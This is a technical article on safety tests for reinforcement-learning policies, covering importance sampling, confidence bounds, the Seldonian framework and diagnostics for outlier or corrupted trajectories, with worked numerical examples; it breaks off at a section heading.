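# Safety tests for reinforcement learning when some trajectories are outliers or corrupted: importance sampling and its robust alternatives

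## How a safety test based on importance sampling works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. The program follows a *policy*, which gives the probability of each available action in every situation. A policy might set the insulin dose before each meal of a person with diabetes, or choose which advertisement a website visitor sees next. After a policy has run for a while, a learning algorithm can use its records to find a better one. But the new policy hasn't been used yet, and a bad policy can cost money or injure someone. A safety test is a rule for deciding whether the new policy may run, using only the old policy's records.

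*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) studies advertising for a company whose website drew hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. It also points to anesthesia and the control of neural prostheses as areas where, as in advertising, a new policy needs to be evaluated before it is run because running it is risky.

To test an image classifier, one can run it on stored, labelled images and count the mistakes. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on safe learning algorithms, explains that this method fails in reinforcement learning because the choice of policy changes which data arise. For example, if the new policy would have given a larger dose at breakfast, the log does not contain the blood sugar that would have followed.

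### Trajectories, returns and the two policies

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the policy picks an action $A_t$. A reward $R_t$ and a new state follow, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The record of one episode from start to finish is a *trajectory*:

$$H = (S_0, A_0, R_0, \ldots, S_{T-1}, A_{T-1}, R_{T-1}).$$

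The *return* $g(H)$ is the sum of the rewards in the trajectory, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. Throughout, returns lie between 0 and 1. If rewards have known limits, we can rescale any return to this interval by subtracting the smallest possible return and dividing by the range. The *performance* $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return.

The *behavior policy*, $\pi_b$, produced the log. The *evaluation policy*, $\pi_e$, is the new policy under test, which nobody has run. Estimating $J(\pi_e)$ from trajectories of $\pi_b$ is called *off-policy evaluation*. A safety test also computes a *lower confidence bound* from the data, a number that lies below $J(\pi_e)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The test accepts $\pi_e$ only if this bound reaches a threshold, normally the known performance $J(\pi_b)$ of the policy already in use.

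### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Here the samples are trajectories. Under a policy $\pi$, a trajectory has probability

$$\Pr(H\mid\pi) = d_0(S_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(A_t\mid S_t)\; p(R_t, S_{t+1}\mid S_t, A_t),$$

where $d_0$ gives the chance of each starting state and $p$ describes how the environment responds. Neither $d_0$ nor $p$ depends on the policy, so both cancel when one divides the probability under $\pi_e$ by the probability under $\pi_b$. What remains is the *importance weight*:

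$$w(H) = \frac{\Pr(H\mid\pi_e)}{\Pr(H\mid\pi_b)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_e(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid S_t)}.$$

The cancellation makes the method practical because the weights depend only on the probabilities that the two policies assign to the recorded actions, and don't require a model of the patient's metabolism or the visitor's taste. A trajectory gets a weight above 1 if $\pi_e$ is more likely than $\pi_b$ to produce it, and below 1 if $\pi_e$ is less likely to.

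Multiplying a trajectory's return by its weight gives the *weighted return*, and its expected value is exactly the quantity wanted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(H)\,g(H)] = \sum_H \Pr(H\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(H\mid\pi_e)}{\Pr(H\mid\pi_b)}\,g(H) = \sum_H \Pr(H\mid\pi_e)\,g(H) = J(\pi_e).$$

The middle step requires *coverage*, which means that every action $\pi_e$ might take in a state must also have a positive probability under $\pi_b$. Otherwise some trajectories of $\pi_e$ can never appear in the log, and their terms drop out of the sum. Thomas (2015) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting error is on the cautious side, because returns are never negative and missing terms can therefore only pull the expected estimate below $J(\pi_e)$. When coverage holds, setting $g(H)=1$ in the same derivation shows that the weights have an expected value of exactly 1.

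With $n$ trajectories $H_1,\ldots,H_n$, there are several ways to combine them. Ordinary importance sampling (IS) averages the weighted returns:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(H_i)\,g(H_i).$$

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w(H_i)\,g(H_i)}{\sum_i w(H_i)}.$$

IS is unbiased but can give estimates far above 1, even though no policy performs better than 1. WIS is a weighted average of returns, so it always stays between 0 and 1, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and WIS equals that trajectory's return, which estimates the performance of the policy that collected the data instead of the policy being evaluated. The bias fades as $n$ grows, because the weights average 1 and their sum approaches $n$. Without coverage, IS underestimates performance on average, but WIS can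 overestimate it. Thomas gives a two-outcome example in which the true value is 0.5 and WIS converges to 1.

Per-decision importance sampling starts from the observation that an action cannot affect a reward that came before it. Each reward therefore needs only the ratios up to its own step:

$$\mathrm{PDIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_t^i\prod_{j=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(A_j^i\mid S_j^i)}{\pi_b(A_j^i\mid S_j^i)}.$$

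It is unbiased under the same coverage condition. If the only nonzero reward comes at the last step, it is the same as IS.

### A ten-step example

For example, in a problem with ten steps and two actions, A and B, the behavior policy might pick each action with probability 0.5, while the evaluation policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Each A in a trajectory then multiplies its weight by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each B multiplies it by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The largest possible weight is $1.6^{10} \approx 110$, for a trajectory that takes A at every step.

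Each trajectory ends in success (return 1) or failure (return 0). The behavior policy succeeds 30% of the time, so its performance is 0.30, which is the test's threshold. The evaluation policy's true performance is 0.20, so it should fail the test. Both values would follow if a trajectory succeeded with probability $(14-K)/30$, where $K$ is the number of times the policy takes the first action. $K$ averages 5 under the behavior policy and 8 under the evaluation policy.

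| First actions, $K$ | Weight | Share of behavior trajectories | Share of evaluation trajectories | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0017 | 4.4% | 0.007% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 24.6% | 2.6% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 4.4% | 30.2% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

The safety test has $n = 1{,}500$ trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$.

Jiang and Xie (2025) use a similar set-up in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* to criticize importance sampling. Their example has one state, two actions and a uniformly random behavior policy. The problem is easy, yet the worst-case error of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps.

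### The test, step by step

The procedure in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) first splits the logged trajectories, putting a fifth in a training set and the rest in a test set. The learning algorithm uses the training set to find one *candidate policy*, preferably one that looks likely to pass the safety test. This candidate becomes the evaluation policy.

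Splitting the data avoids the problem of multiple comparisons. If an engineer tests two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing, and deploys whichever passes, the chance of deploying a bad policy can be as high as 10%, and a real search considers far more than two policies. With the split, the test set is used only once, to test one policy. If that policy fails, the next attempt needs entirely new data for its test, according to the UMass tutorial.

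Next comes the weighted return of every trajectory in the test set, and then the step from an average to a bound. For that one needs a *concentration inequality*, a theorem that limits how far a sample average can stray from the true mean. The simplest is Hoeffding's. Let $X_1,\ldots,X_n$ be independent random variables with mean $\mu$, each lying between 0 and $b$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

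$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \;-\; b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The $X_i$ are the weighted returns, $\mu$ is $J(\pi_e)$, and $b$ is the largest possible weight, since no return exceeds 1. If the right-hand side reaches the threshold, the candidate replaces the old policy. Otherwise, the algorithm reports "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays.

In the example, the square root is 0.0316 and $b$ is 110, so the margin is about 3.47. The IS average will be about 0.20, which puts the lower bound near −3.27. The bad policy fails, as it should, but almost any other policy would fail too. Suppose an evaluation policy has the same action probabilities and a true performance of 0.40, which is well above the threshold. Shrinking Hoeffding's margin to 0.10 would take roughly 1.8 million trajectories. Even a policy that always succeeds would need about 37,000 to pass.

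The lower bound is far looser on longer problems. Thomas and colleagues tested it with 100,000 trajectories from a 20-step task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. This is because the inequality depends on the largest possible weighted return, around $10^{9.4}$ here, whether or not it ever occurs. They therefore developed a new inequality that first cuts off the long upper tail of the weighted returns.

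Approximate methods give tighter bounds. Student's t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates its spread by resampling the data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it relies on a false but reasonable assumption of this kind. They compared the methods on a skewed distribution chosen to resemble weighted returns, computing 95% bounds in 100,000 trials at each sample size. The tail-cutting bound never exceeded the true mean, which shows how conservative it is. The t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the sample size grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout. In a larger repeat of the experiment in the dissertation, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

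WIS is another popular shortcut. Its estimate always lies between 0 and 1, so one can put $b=1$ into Hoeffding's formula. In the example, the margin drops to 0.032, which gives a usable lower bound of about 0.17. A policy worth 0.40 would typically get a bound of 0.37 and pass. But Hoeffding's inequality requires independent terms, and the shared denominator in WIS makes every term depend on all the others. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) points out that the guarantee then no longer follows, though practitioners favor WIS because it works better with less data. In the example, the standard error of WIS is about 0.04, which is larger than the margin, so the supposed 95% bound exceeds the true value much more often than one time in twenty.

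### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned this kind of test into a general recipe, which they published in *Science* in 2019. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An algorithm $a$ receives random data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$. The user supplies a function $g_{\text{bad}}$ that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated error rate $\delta$. The algorithm is *Seldonian* if

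$$\Pr\big(g_{\text{bad}}(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For a policy that must not do worse than its predecessor, the function is $g_{\text{bad}}(\pi) = J(\pi_b) - J(\pi)$, and the condition becomes

$$\Pr\big(J(a(D)) \ge J(\pi_b)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The constraint applies to the Seldonian algorithm itself, so the designer has to satisfy it before anyone uses the algorithm. A doctor using the algorithm needs to recognize a bad outcome but does not need to know how likely each policy is to cause one. In one demonstration, the policy set insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, each trajectory was one day, and the bad outcome was dangerously low blood sugar. Across 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements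 with three to six months of data.

The guarantee's probability is taken over the data sets that could have been collected. When $\delta=0.05$, a bad candidate policy will pass on at most 5% of those data sets. If nearly every candidate is bad, most of the few that pass may be bad too, so the guarantee does not imply that 95% of passing policies are good. It also does not ensure improvement, since an algorithm that always returns the old policy satisfies it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing policy that another algorithm trained.

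### Two recent tests, one without weights

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then tune a language model for helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, and test this candidate for safety on held-out prompts. The cost model scores the candidate's responses, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on their average cost. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

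Neither this test nor the proof of its guarantee uses importance weights or any other ratio of policies, because the test measures the cost of the candidate's own responses. Each prompt therefore counts equally, and none is multiplied by a weight such as 110. A ratio of policies does appear earlier, in training, where it is used to penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The test can use the candidate's own responses because a language model can answer held-out prompts in a laboratory where no user reads the answers, whereas a new insulin policy can be tried this way only in a simulator.

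Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small model at $\delta = 0.1$ and saw no failures. If the trials are independent, 30 without a failure are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But the trials used resampled data, and they used the same cost model to define harm and to score the results, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

Importance weights are still used where a new policy cannot be tried out before deployment. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) choose policies for an agent that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, such as a warehouse robot working among other firms' robots. Their test combines importance weights with an estimated model of the environment and the teammates, then applies either the 2015 tail-cutting bound or a t-test. They added the model because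 plain importance sampling is too inefficient for large problems with many agents.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The formulas rely on coverage, independent trajectories, and correct records of the probabilities with which $\pi_b$ chose its actions. The test also relies on the environment staying the same between logging and deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantees are only approximate if the environment drifts, and mention that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason. The language-model test has the same weakness, since users may change what they ask or rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

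A less obvious assumption is that the data are clean. Ozisik and Thomas observe that existing safe algorithms assume data free of errors, missing entries and malicious attacks, which real pipelines seldom produce. Their example is a proposed treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its training data came from doctors' handwritten notes in intensive care, which can contain the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name.

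Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the $n$ trajectories are independent and that $\pi_b$ produced all of them. If even one record in the test set is mistyped or invented, the $1-\delta$ guarantee is no longer proven. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists machine-checked proofs of Seldonian guarantees among recent work, but a proof checker can check only that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, not whether the data satisfy them, which can depend on whether a nurse entered the right dose.

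## Why a few trajectories decide the estimate, and how to detect it

A log of 1,500 trajectories from the ten-step example contains, on average, about 16 in which the behavior policy took action A nine or ten times. These make up 1.07% of the log but carry 37.6% of the total weight, because the evaluation policy would take A that often in 37.6% of its own trajectories. Trajectories with five or fewer A's make up 62% of the log and carry 3.3% of the weight. If a clerk records one failure as a success, the IS estimate rises by more than a third when the trajectory has A at every step, but by less than a tenth of a percent when it has five A's.

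### Why the weights have a long tail

The logarithm of an importance weight is a sum with one term per step, and a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal. The weight is therefore roughly lognormal, so most values are near zero and a few are very large.

In the example, a typical trajectory has five A's and a weight of 0.11. That amounts to a factor of 0.8 per step, and the typical weight keeps shrinking as trajectories get longer. But the average weight is exactly 1 at every length, so a few rare weights have to grow to make up for the rest. The mean squared weight, which determines the variance, grows too:

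$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2] = \left(0.5\times 1.6^2 + 0.5\times 0.4^2\right)^{10} = 1.36^{10} \approx 21.6.$$

Trajectories with nine or ten A's account for 89% of this figure. The table gives the same quantities for longer versions of the problem.

| Steps | Typical weight | Average weight | Mean squared weight | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 21.6 | 110 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 1 | 469 | 12,000 |
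| 40 | 0.00013 | 1 | 220,000 | 146 million |

Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. They note that one way to avoid it is to test only policies very close to the old one, with per-step ratios that approach 1 as the horizon grows. This is quite restrictive. Keeping the largest weight at 110 over 100 steps would limit any increase in an action's probability to 5% of its old value.

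Thomas plotted a histogram of 500,000 weighted returns for a gridworld, a small board of squares that a program crosses one move at a time. Of these, 357,160 fell into the first column.

For the car that has to climb a hill, the largest possible weighted return is far larger than any in the log. This maximum is about $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion, and assumes a successful trajectory in which the largest ratio between the two policies, about 3, occurs at every step. The largest of the 100,000 weighted returns that Thomas and colleagues computed was only about 316. It contributed less than 2% of the average, so no single trajectory dominated the estimate. But one trajectory at the possible maximum would have raised the average from 0.191 to about 25,000.

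### How far one trajectory can move the estimate

Adding a value $x$ to $n$ values with mean $m$ moves the mean by $(x-m)/(n+1)$. This shift is bounded only if $x$ is bounded. For IS, the bound on $x$ is the largest possible weight. If the ten-step log gives an estimate of 0.20, adding one successful trajectory with ten A's raises it to 0.27. In the 20-step version, adding one with 20 A's would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 8.25.

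For WIS, if the existing weights sum to $W$ and the estimate is $\hat v$, adding a trajectory with weight $w$ and return $g$ gives

$$\hat v_{\text{new}} = \frac{W\hat v + w g}{W + w},$$

which always lies between $\hat v$ and $g$. With $W = 1{,}500$, the same addition raises the ten-step estimate from 0.20 to 0.25. In the 20-step version, however, it raises the estimate to 0.91, because the new trajectory has eight times the weight of all the others together. If that trajectory had failed, the estimate would have dropped to 0.02. WIS has limited the damage, but the result is now nearly a copy of one trajectory's return. It may also be harder to notice. An analyst who sees an estimate of 8.25 knows at once that something is wrong, while 0.91 just looks like a very good policy.

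### Genuine and corrupted outliers

Deleting the trajectories with the largest weights removes the most informative records in clean data, since they show what happens when someone acts as the evaluation policy would. In the example, deleting every trajectory with nine or ten A's, all of them genuine, lowers the IS estimate from 0.20 to about 0.14. It also makes this bad policy look better under WIS, raising that estimate to about 0.23, because the deleted trajectories succeed less often than the rest.

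Corrupted records can get large weights in several ways. If a nurse records one B as an A, the weight is multiplied by four. If the log gives the behavior policy's probability for one action as 0.05 instead of 0.5, the weight is ten times too large. A faulty sensor can report a state where the evaluation policy is much more likely to take the recorded action. Gabbay, Guan and Almagor (2025), in *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, warn that even duplicate records and entry mistakes can drastically alter causal conclusions. Someone could also tamper with the data, particularly when they come from many sources. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) lists hospitals, registries, contractors, vendors and brokers among the sources that analysts often pool.

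An analyst can't tell from the data alone whether an outlier is genuine. A forged trajectory with ten A's and a success contains nothing impossible, and its weight is computed correctly. An uncorrupted log of 1,500 trajectories has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such record, so finding one is little reason for suspicion. The chance of two or more is about 1.7%, and of three or more about 0.1%. But calculating these chances requires knowing how often trajectories with ten A's succeed, and a real log has only one or two examples from which to estimate that.

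One could also check whether the weights average 1, as they should. In the example, this check would not reliably detect one forged trajectory, because the trajectory moves the average by only 0.07, less than the average's standard error of 0.12.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, developed a formal test of whether a small group of records has more influence than chance would produce. The test divides the remaining data into blocks, finds the largest influence in each block, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The fitted distribution then gives the probability of an influence as large as the group's. When the data have heavy tails and the group has a fixed size, the right distribution is the Fréchet, which is also heavy-tailed. Very large influences are then expected, so the test gives little reason to call one excessive. Konrad and Kuschnig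 derived the test for least-squares regression and tried it on data from economics, biology and algorithmic fairness, so its performance on importance weights is an open question. Even a clear rejection would show only that the influence is unlikely under the assumed distribution, which might be wrong.

### Effective sample size

The most common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which converts a set of unequal weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted records:

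$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when all weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. In the example, the average weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 21.6, so the 1,500 trajectories have an effective sample size of about $1{,}500/21.6 \approx 69$. Running the evaluation policy 69 times would estimate its success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is barely small enough to distinguish it from the threshold of 0.30. In the 20-step version, the effective sample size is about three.

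The formula is seriously flawed because it relies on the same weights whose reliability is in doubt. In the example, trajectories with ten A's make up 10.7% of those the evaluation policy produces, but about 23% of logs contain none. The effective sample size is about 122 for these logs, about 78 for logs with one such trajectory, and about 62 for logs with two, so the diagnostic looks best when the most important evidence is missing.

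The statisticians Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis object to diagnostics of this kind for a similar reason. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend a diagnostic that is not itself an importance sampling estimate. They propose checking that the largest weight's share of the total is below a fixed limit, such as 0.01. In the example, one trajectory with ten A's has a share of about 7%, and the log would need around 11,000 trajectories to bring that below 1%. Even a log without such a trajectory fails the check, because a single trajectory with nine A's then has a share of 2%. However, the largest share can vary a lot from one log to another, even when the logs are large.

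The effective sample size and the largest share don't depend on the returns. Whether a trajectory with ten A's succeeded or failed makes no difference to either, even though a failure adds nothing to the numerator in IS.

### The Pareto tail index

Vehtari and colleagues estimate the shape of the tail instead. Their method takes the $M$ largest weights, with $M$ the smaller of $0.2n$ and $3\sqrt n$, rounded down. For 1,500 trajectories that means the top 116. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the part of these weights above a cutoff $u$:

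$$\Pr(w > u + y \mid w > u) = \left(1 + \frac{k y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$ sets how heavy the tail is. For positive $k$, only moments of order below $1/k$ are finite, so the variance is infinite when $k \geq 0.5$ and the mean is infinite when $k \geq 1$.

The estimated value, $\hat k$, indicates how much data the analyst needs. Their rule of thumb for the minimum sample size is $10^{1/(1-k)}$, which gives 100 for $k = 0.5$, about 2,200 for $k = 0.7$ and 10 billion for $k = 0.9$. Turning the rule around gives a warning threshold of

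$$\hat k > \min\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} n},\; 0.7\right).$$

The threshold for $k$ is 0.5 for 100 trajectories, about 0.69 for 1,500, and 0.7 for anything above roughly 2,000. At $k = 0.7$, halving the error takes about ten times as much data, compared with four times in ordinary sampling. These figures assume that the analyst has smoothed the largest weights using the fitted distribution. With raw weights, a $k$ of 0.5 is already cause for concern.

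Because the weights in a safety test have a maximum, their variance is finite and their tail can't be truly heavy, but this is only reassuring for an infinitely large log. In a real log, if the largest observed weight is far below the maximum, the average behaves as though there were no maximum. Vehtari and colleagues showed this by taking 10,000 draws from a bell-shaped distribution with somewhat heavy tails and reweighting them to match a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions. By 128 dimensions, only a few of the 10,000 weights were noticeably different from zero, and at 1,024 dimensions the maximum was about $2\times 10^{77}$. The diagnostic showed the deterioration, even though the weights had a maximum in every case and the textbook conditions for importance sampling held throughout. The mountain-car log has the same problem, since its largest observed value was some eight million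 times smaller than the largest possible one.

The tail index can also miss a heavy tail, as in an example by Chatterjee and Diaconis where the tail looks thin in small samples. Vehtari and colleagues say they have seen this only with very small samples in their own simulations and applications. Logged decisions could still produce something similar if the evaluation policy relies on a sequence of actions that the behavior policy almost never takes. The method also fits a smooth curve, so $\hat k$ isn't very meaningful in the running example, where the weights take only eleven different values. It is better suited to policies whose probabilities vary from state to state. A high $\hat k$ is a reason to distrust the estimate as a whole, but it does not identify a corrupted record.

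### Showing the decisive records to an expert

Someone who knows the subject may be able to judge a record that statistics can't. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, proposed a way of choosing which records to show. They define a record's influence as the change in the estimate when one removes it. For trajectory $j$ the formulas are

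$$I_j^{\text{IS}} = \frac{\hat v - w_j g_j}{n-1}, \qquad I_j^{\text{WIS}} = \frac{w_j}{W - w_j}\,(\hat v - g_j),$$

where $W$ is again the sum of all weights. These are exact and cheap to compute, because they don't require a fresh estimate for every removal. Dividing the absolute influence by the estimate gives a percentage, and in their experiments anything above 5% goes to an expert.

The next table applies the formulas to the running example, with an estimate of 0.20 and a total weight of 1,500.

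| Trajectory | Weight | Influence on IS | Influence on WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten A's, success | 110 | 37% | 32% |
| Ten A's, failure | 110 | 0.07% | 7.9% |
| Nine A's, success | 27 | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| Nine A's, failure | 27 | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Eight A's, success | 6.9 | 2.2% | 1.8% |

An expert would have to look at about three trajectories for IS and four for WIS, which is a reasonable workload for a log of 1,500. The two lists differ because failures with ten A's matter only for WIS. Gottesman and colleagues computed influences for IS, WIS and per-decision importance sampling on one data set from a simulator of tumor growth and chemotherapy, and they also found that the five most influential trajectories were different for each estimator. A trajectory's influence depends on both the data and the estimator, so the review has to use the same estimator as the safety test.

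If the expert finds the flagged records typical, the estimate is somewhat more credible. If one looks wrong, the analyst can reject the whole evaluation, remove or correct the record and recompute, or restrict the conclusion to cases that don't depend on it. In the tumor simulator, the procedure gave sensible results in four test cases. With plenty of data, it flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With too little data, it found an influential sequence leading to a state with no relevant continuation in the log, and the error was 38%. In the third case, the flagged records were typical and the error was 8%. In the fourth, they were extreme outliers that a clinician would recognize as atypical, and the error was 23%.

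They then applied the method to records of real patients with dangerously low blood pressure from the public intensive-care database MIMIC-III. The evaluation log had 346 trajectories with 6,863 transitions (single steps from one state to the next). The possible actions were 16 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The evaluation policy chose the action doctors had taken most often in the 50 most similar patient states. For this experiment they used fitted Q-evaluation, an estimator that works with single transitions and no importance weights.

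The method flagged six transitions, and the main text discusses two of them. One accounted for 29% of the estimate. The patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped sharply, yet nobody had given any treatment. An intensive-care doctor found that in the surrounding hours the patient was conscious, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. The doctor concluded that the low value was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant dip. The researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal reading, and the transition no longer exceeded the 5% limit.

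In the other transition, the patient suddenly became less conscious and their blood pressure fell, but treatment came only at the next time step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier also brought the influence below the limit.

These cases show that a review can find plausible errors among thousands of records by looking at only six, but the evidence is otherwise thin. The study relied on one doctor's judgment, with no independent record of what had happened, and the doctor couldn't tell whether the blood pressure reading was an error or a genuine event. The drop in influence after a correction doesn't show that the correction was right, since replacing any unusual value with a normal one tends to have that effect. In a safety test, reviewers who know whether a record helps or hurts the new policy may also examine it more or less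 critically, and the confidence bound doesn't account for this. Hiding the returns from the reviewers would reduce this risk.

### Dropping a few trajectories

Removing trajectories one at a time can miss problems. If the log contains two copies of a corrupted trajectory, removing one leaves the other in place. A more demanding check is to find the smallest group of trajectories whose removal would reverse the test's result.

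*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) developed a check for whether removing a few data points changes the conclusion of an economics study. One example is a randomized trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing a single household changed the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

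Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that checking every group of 16 households in this trial would take more than $10^{46}$ years at one second per group. Broderick and colleagues avoid this search by giving each record a multiplier of 1 and computing how fast the result changes as that multiplier falls toward 0. They rank the records by this rate, add up the largest effects until the sum is big enough to change the conclusion, and then rerun the analysis without those records. If the conclusion changes, this proves it is fragile, but if it doesn't, a different group might still reverse it.

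In the running example, removing three trajectories, or 0.2% of the log, can make the good policy fail the test. The policy's true performance is 0.40. Suppose WIS estimates it exactly. With the shortcut version of Hoeffding's bound, the margin is 0.032, so the policy passes if the estimate is at least 0.332. Removing one successful trajectory with ten A's and two with nine lowers the estimate to 0.326, and the policy fails.

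That result says nothing against the three trajectories, which are genuine, and the policy deserved to pass. Broderick and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They show that a conclusion is fragile, according to their approximation, when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma} \le \mathcal{T}_\alpha,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change needed to reverse the conclusion, $\hat\sigma$ measures the noise in the records' influence, and $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ depends on the shape of the tail and the fraction $\alpha$ that one may drop. It can never exceed $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. Nothing in the condition requires errors in the data or a wrong model. More data doesn't cure the problem either, because $\hat\sigma$ settles at a fixed value while the standard error keeps shrinking. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.068 and $\hat\sigma$ is about 2.3 if success doesn't depend on the actions. The ratio is 0.03,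 and dropping as little as 0.09% of the log might be enough. They advise against discarding fragile results, and suggest treating them as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations. Some of the economic findings they examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

The check has to measure changes in the lower confidence bound, since the estimate and the bound can move in opposite directions. Suppose an analyst applies a t-test to the IS estimate of the bad policy, and the log contains one successful trajectory with ten A's. The estimate is about 0.26 and the lower bound about 0.127. Without that trajectory, the estimate falls to 0.19, but the bound rises slightly to 0.130 because the standard error shrinks by more than half. Based on the change in the estimate, this trajectory would seem decisive, although it has almost no effect on the test's result.

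Approximations can also miss fragile results through masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on regression problems and found that many failed on realistic data. The only one that passed all their tests was a greedy procedure that removes the most influential record, recomputes everything, and repeats. But *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five data points where this procedure also fails. It first removes the point with the largest individual effect, but the most influential group of three doesn't include that point.

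They also give an exact method for estimates that are ratios, and WIS qualifies because it is equivalent to a least-squares regression on the square roots of the weights. Removing a group $S$ lowers the estimate by

$$\hat v - \hat v_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i (g_i - \hat v)}{\sum_{i\notin S} w_i}.$$

To find the worst group of size $k$, the analyst guesses the estimate $v$ after the removal and scores each trajectory by $w_i(g_i - v)$. The analyst then recomputes $v$ without the $k$ highest-scoring trajectories, scores all the trajectories again, and repeats until the group stops changing. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this always finds the worst group, provided the remaining weights never sum to zero.

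The scores also show how masking arises. When the estimate is 0.20, removing only a trajectory with a return of 0.15 would raise it. Once other removals have brought the estimate down to 0.10, removing that same trajectory would lower it. This can't happen when every return is 0 or 1, as in the running example, and the worst group is then the successful trajectories with the largest weights.

An analyst can also drop whole categories of records. The method of Gabbay and colleagues searches for both single records and subpopulations whose removal would bring an estimate into a chosen range. In a hospital log, this might show that a verdict depends on one ward or one blood pressure monitor, which investigators could then inspect.

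Dropping records can show only how much a verdict depends on data already in the log, not how missing trajectories or a few additional ones would change it. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* examines the effect of adding records. Its audit takes a set of records that could plausibly be added, limits how many each source may contribute, and computes how far the worst permitted additions would move the result. This measures vulnerability to such additions and doesn't test whether anyone has tampered with the data. α-security plays a similar role for safety tests by limiting how far added trajectories may weaken the guarantee.

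## How many corrupted trajectories it takes to pass a bad policy

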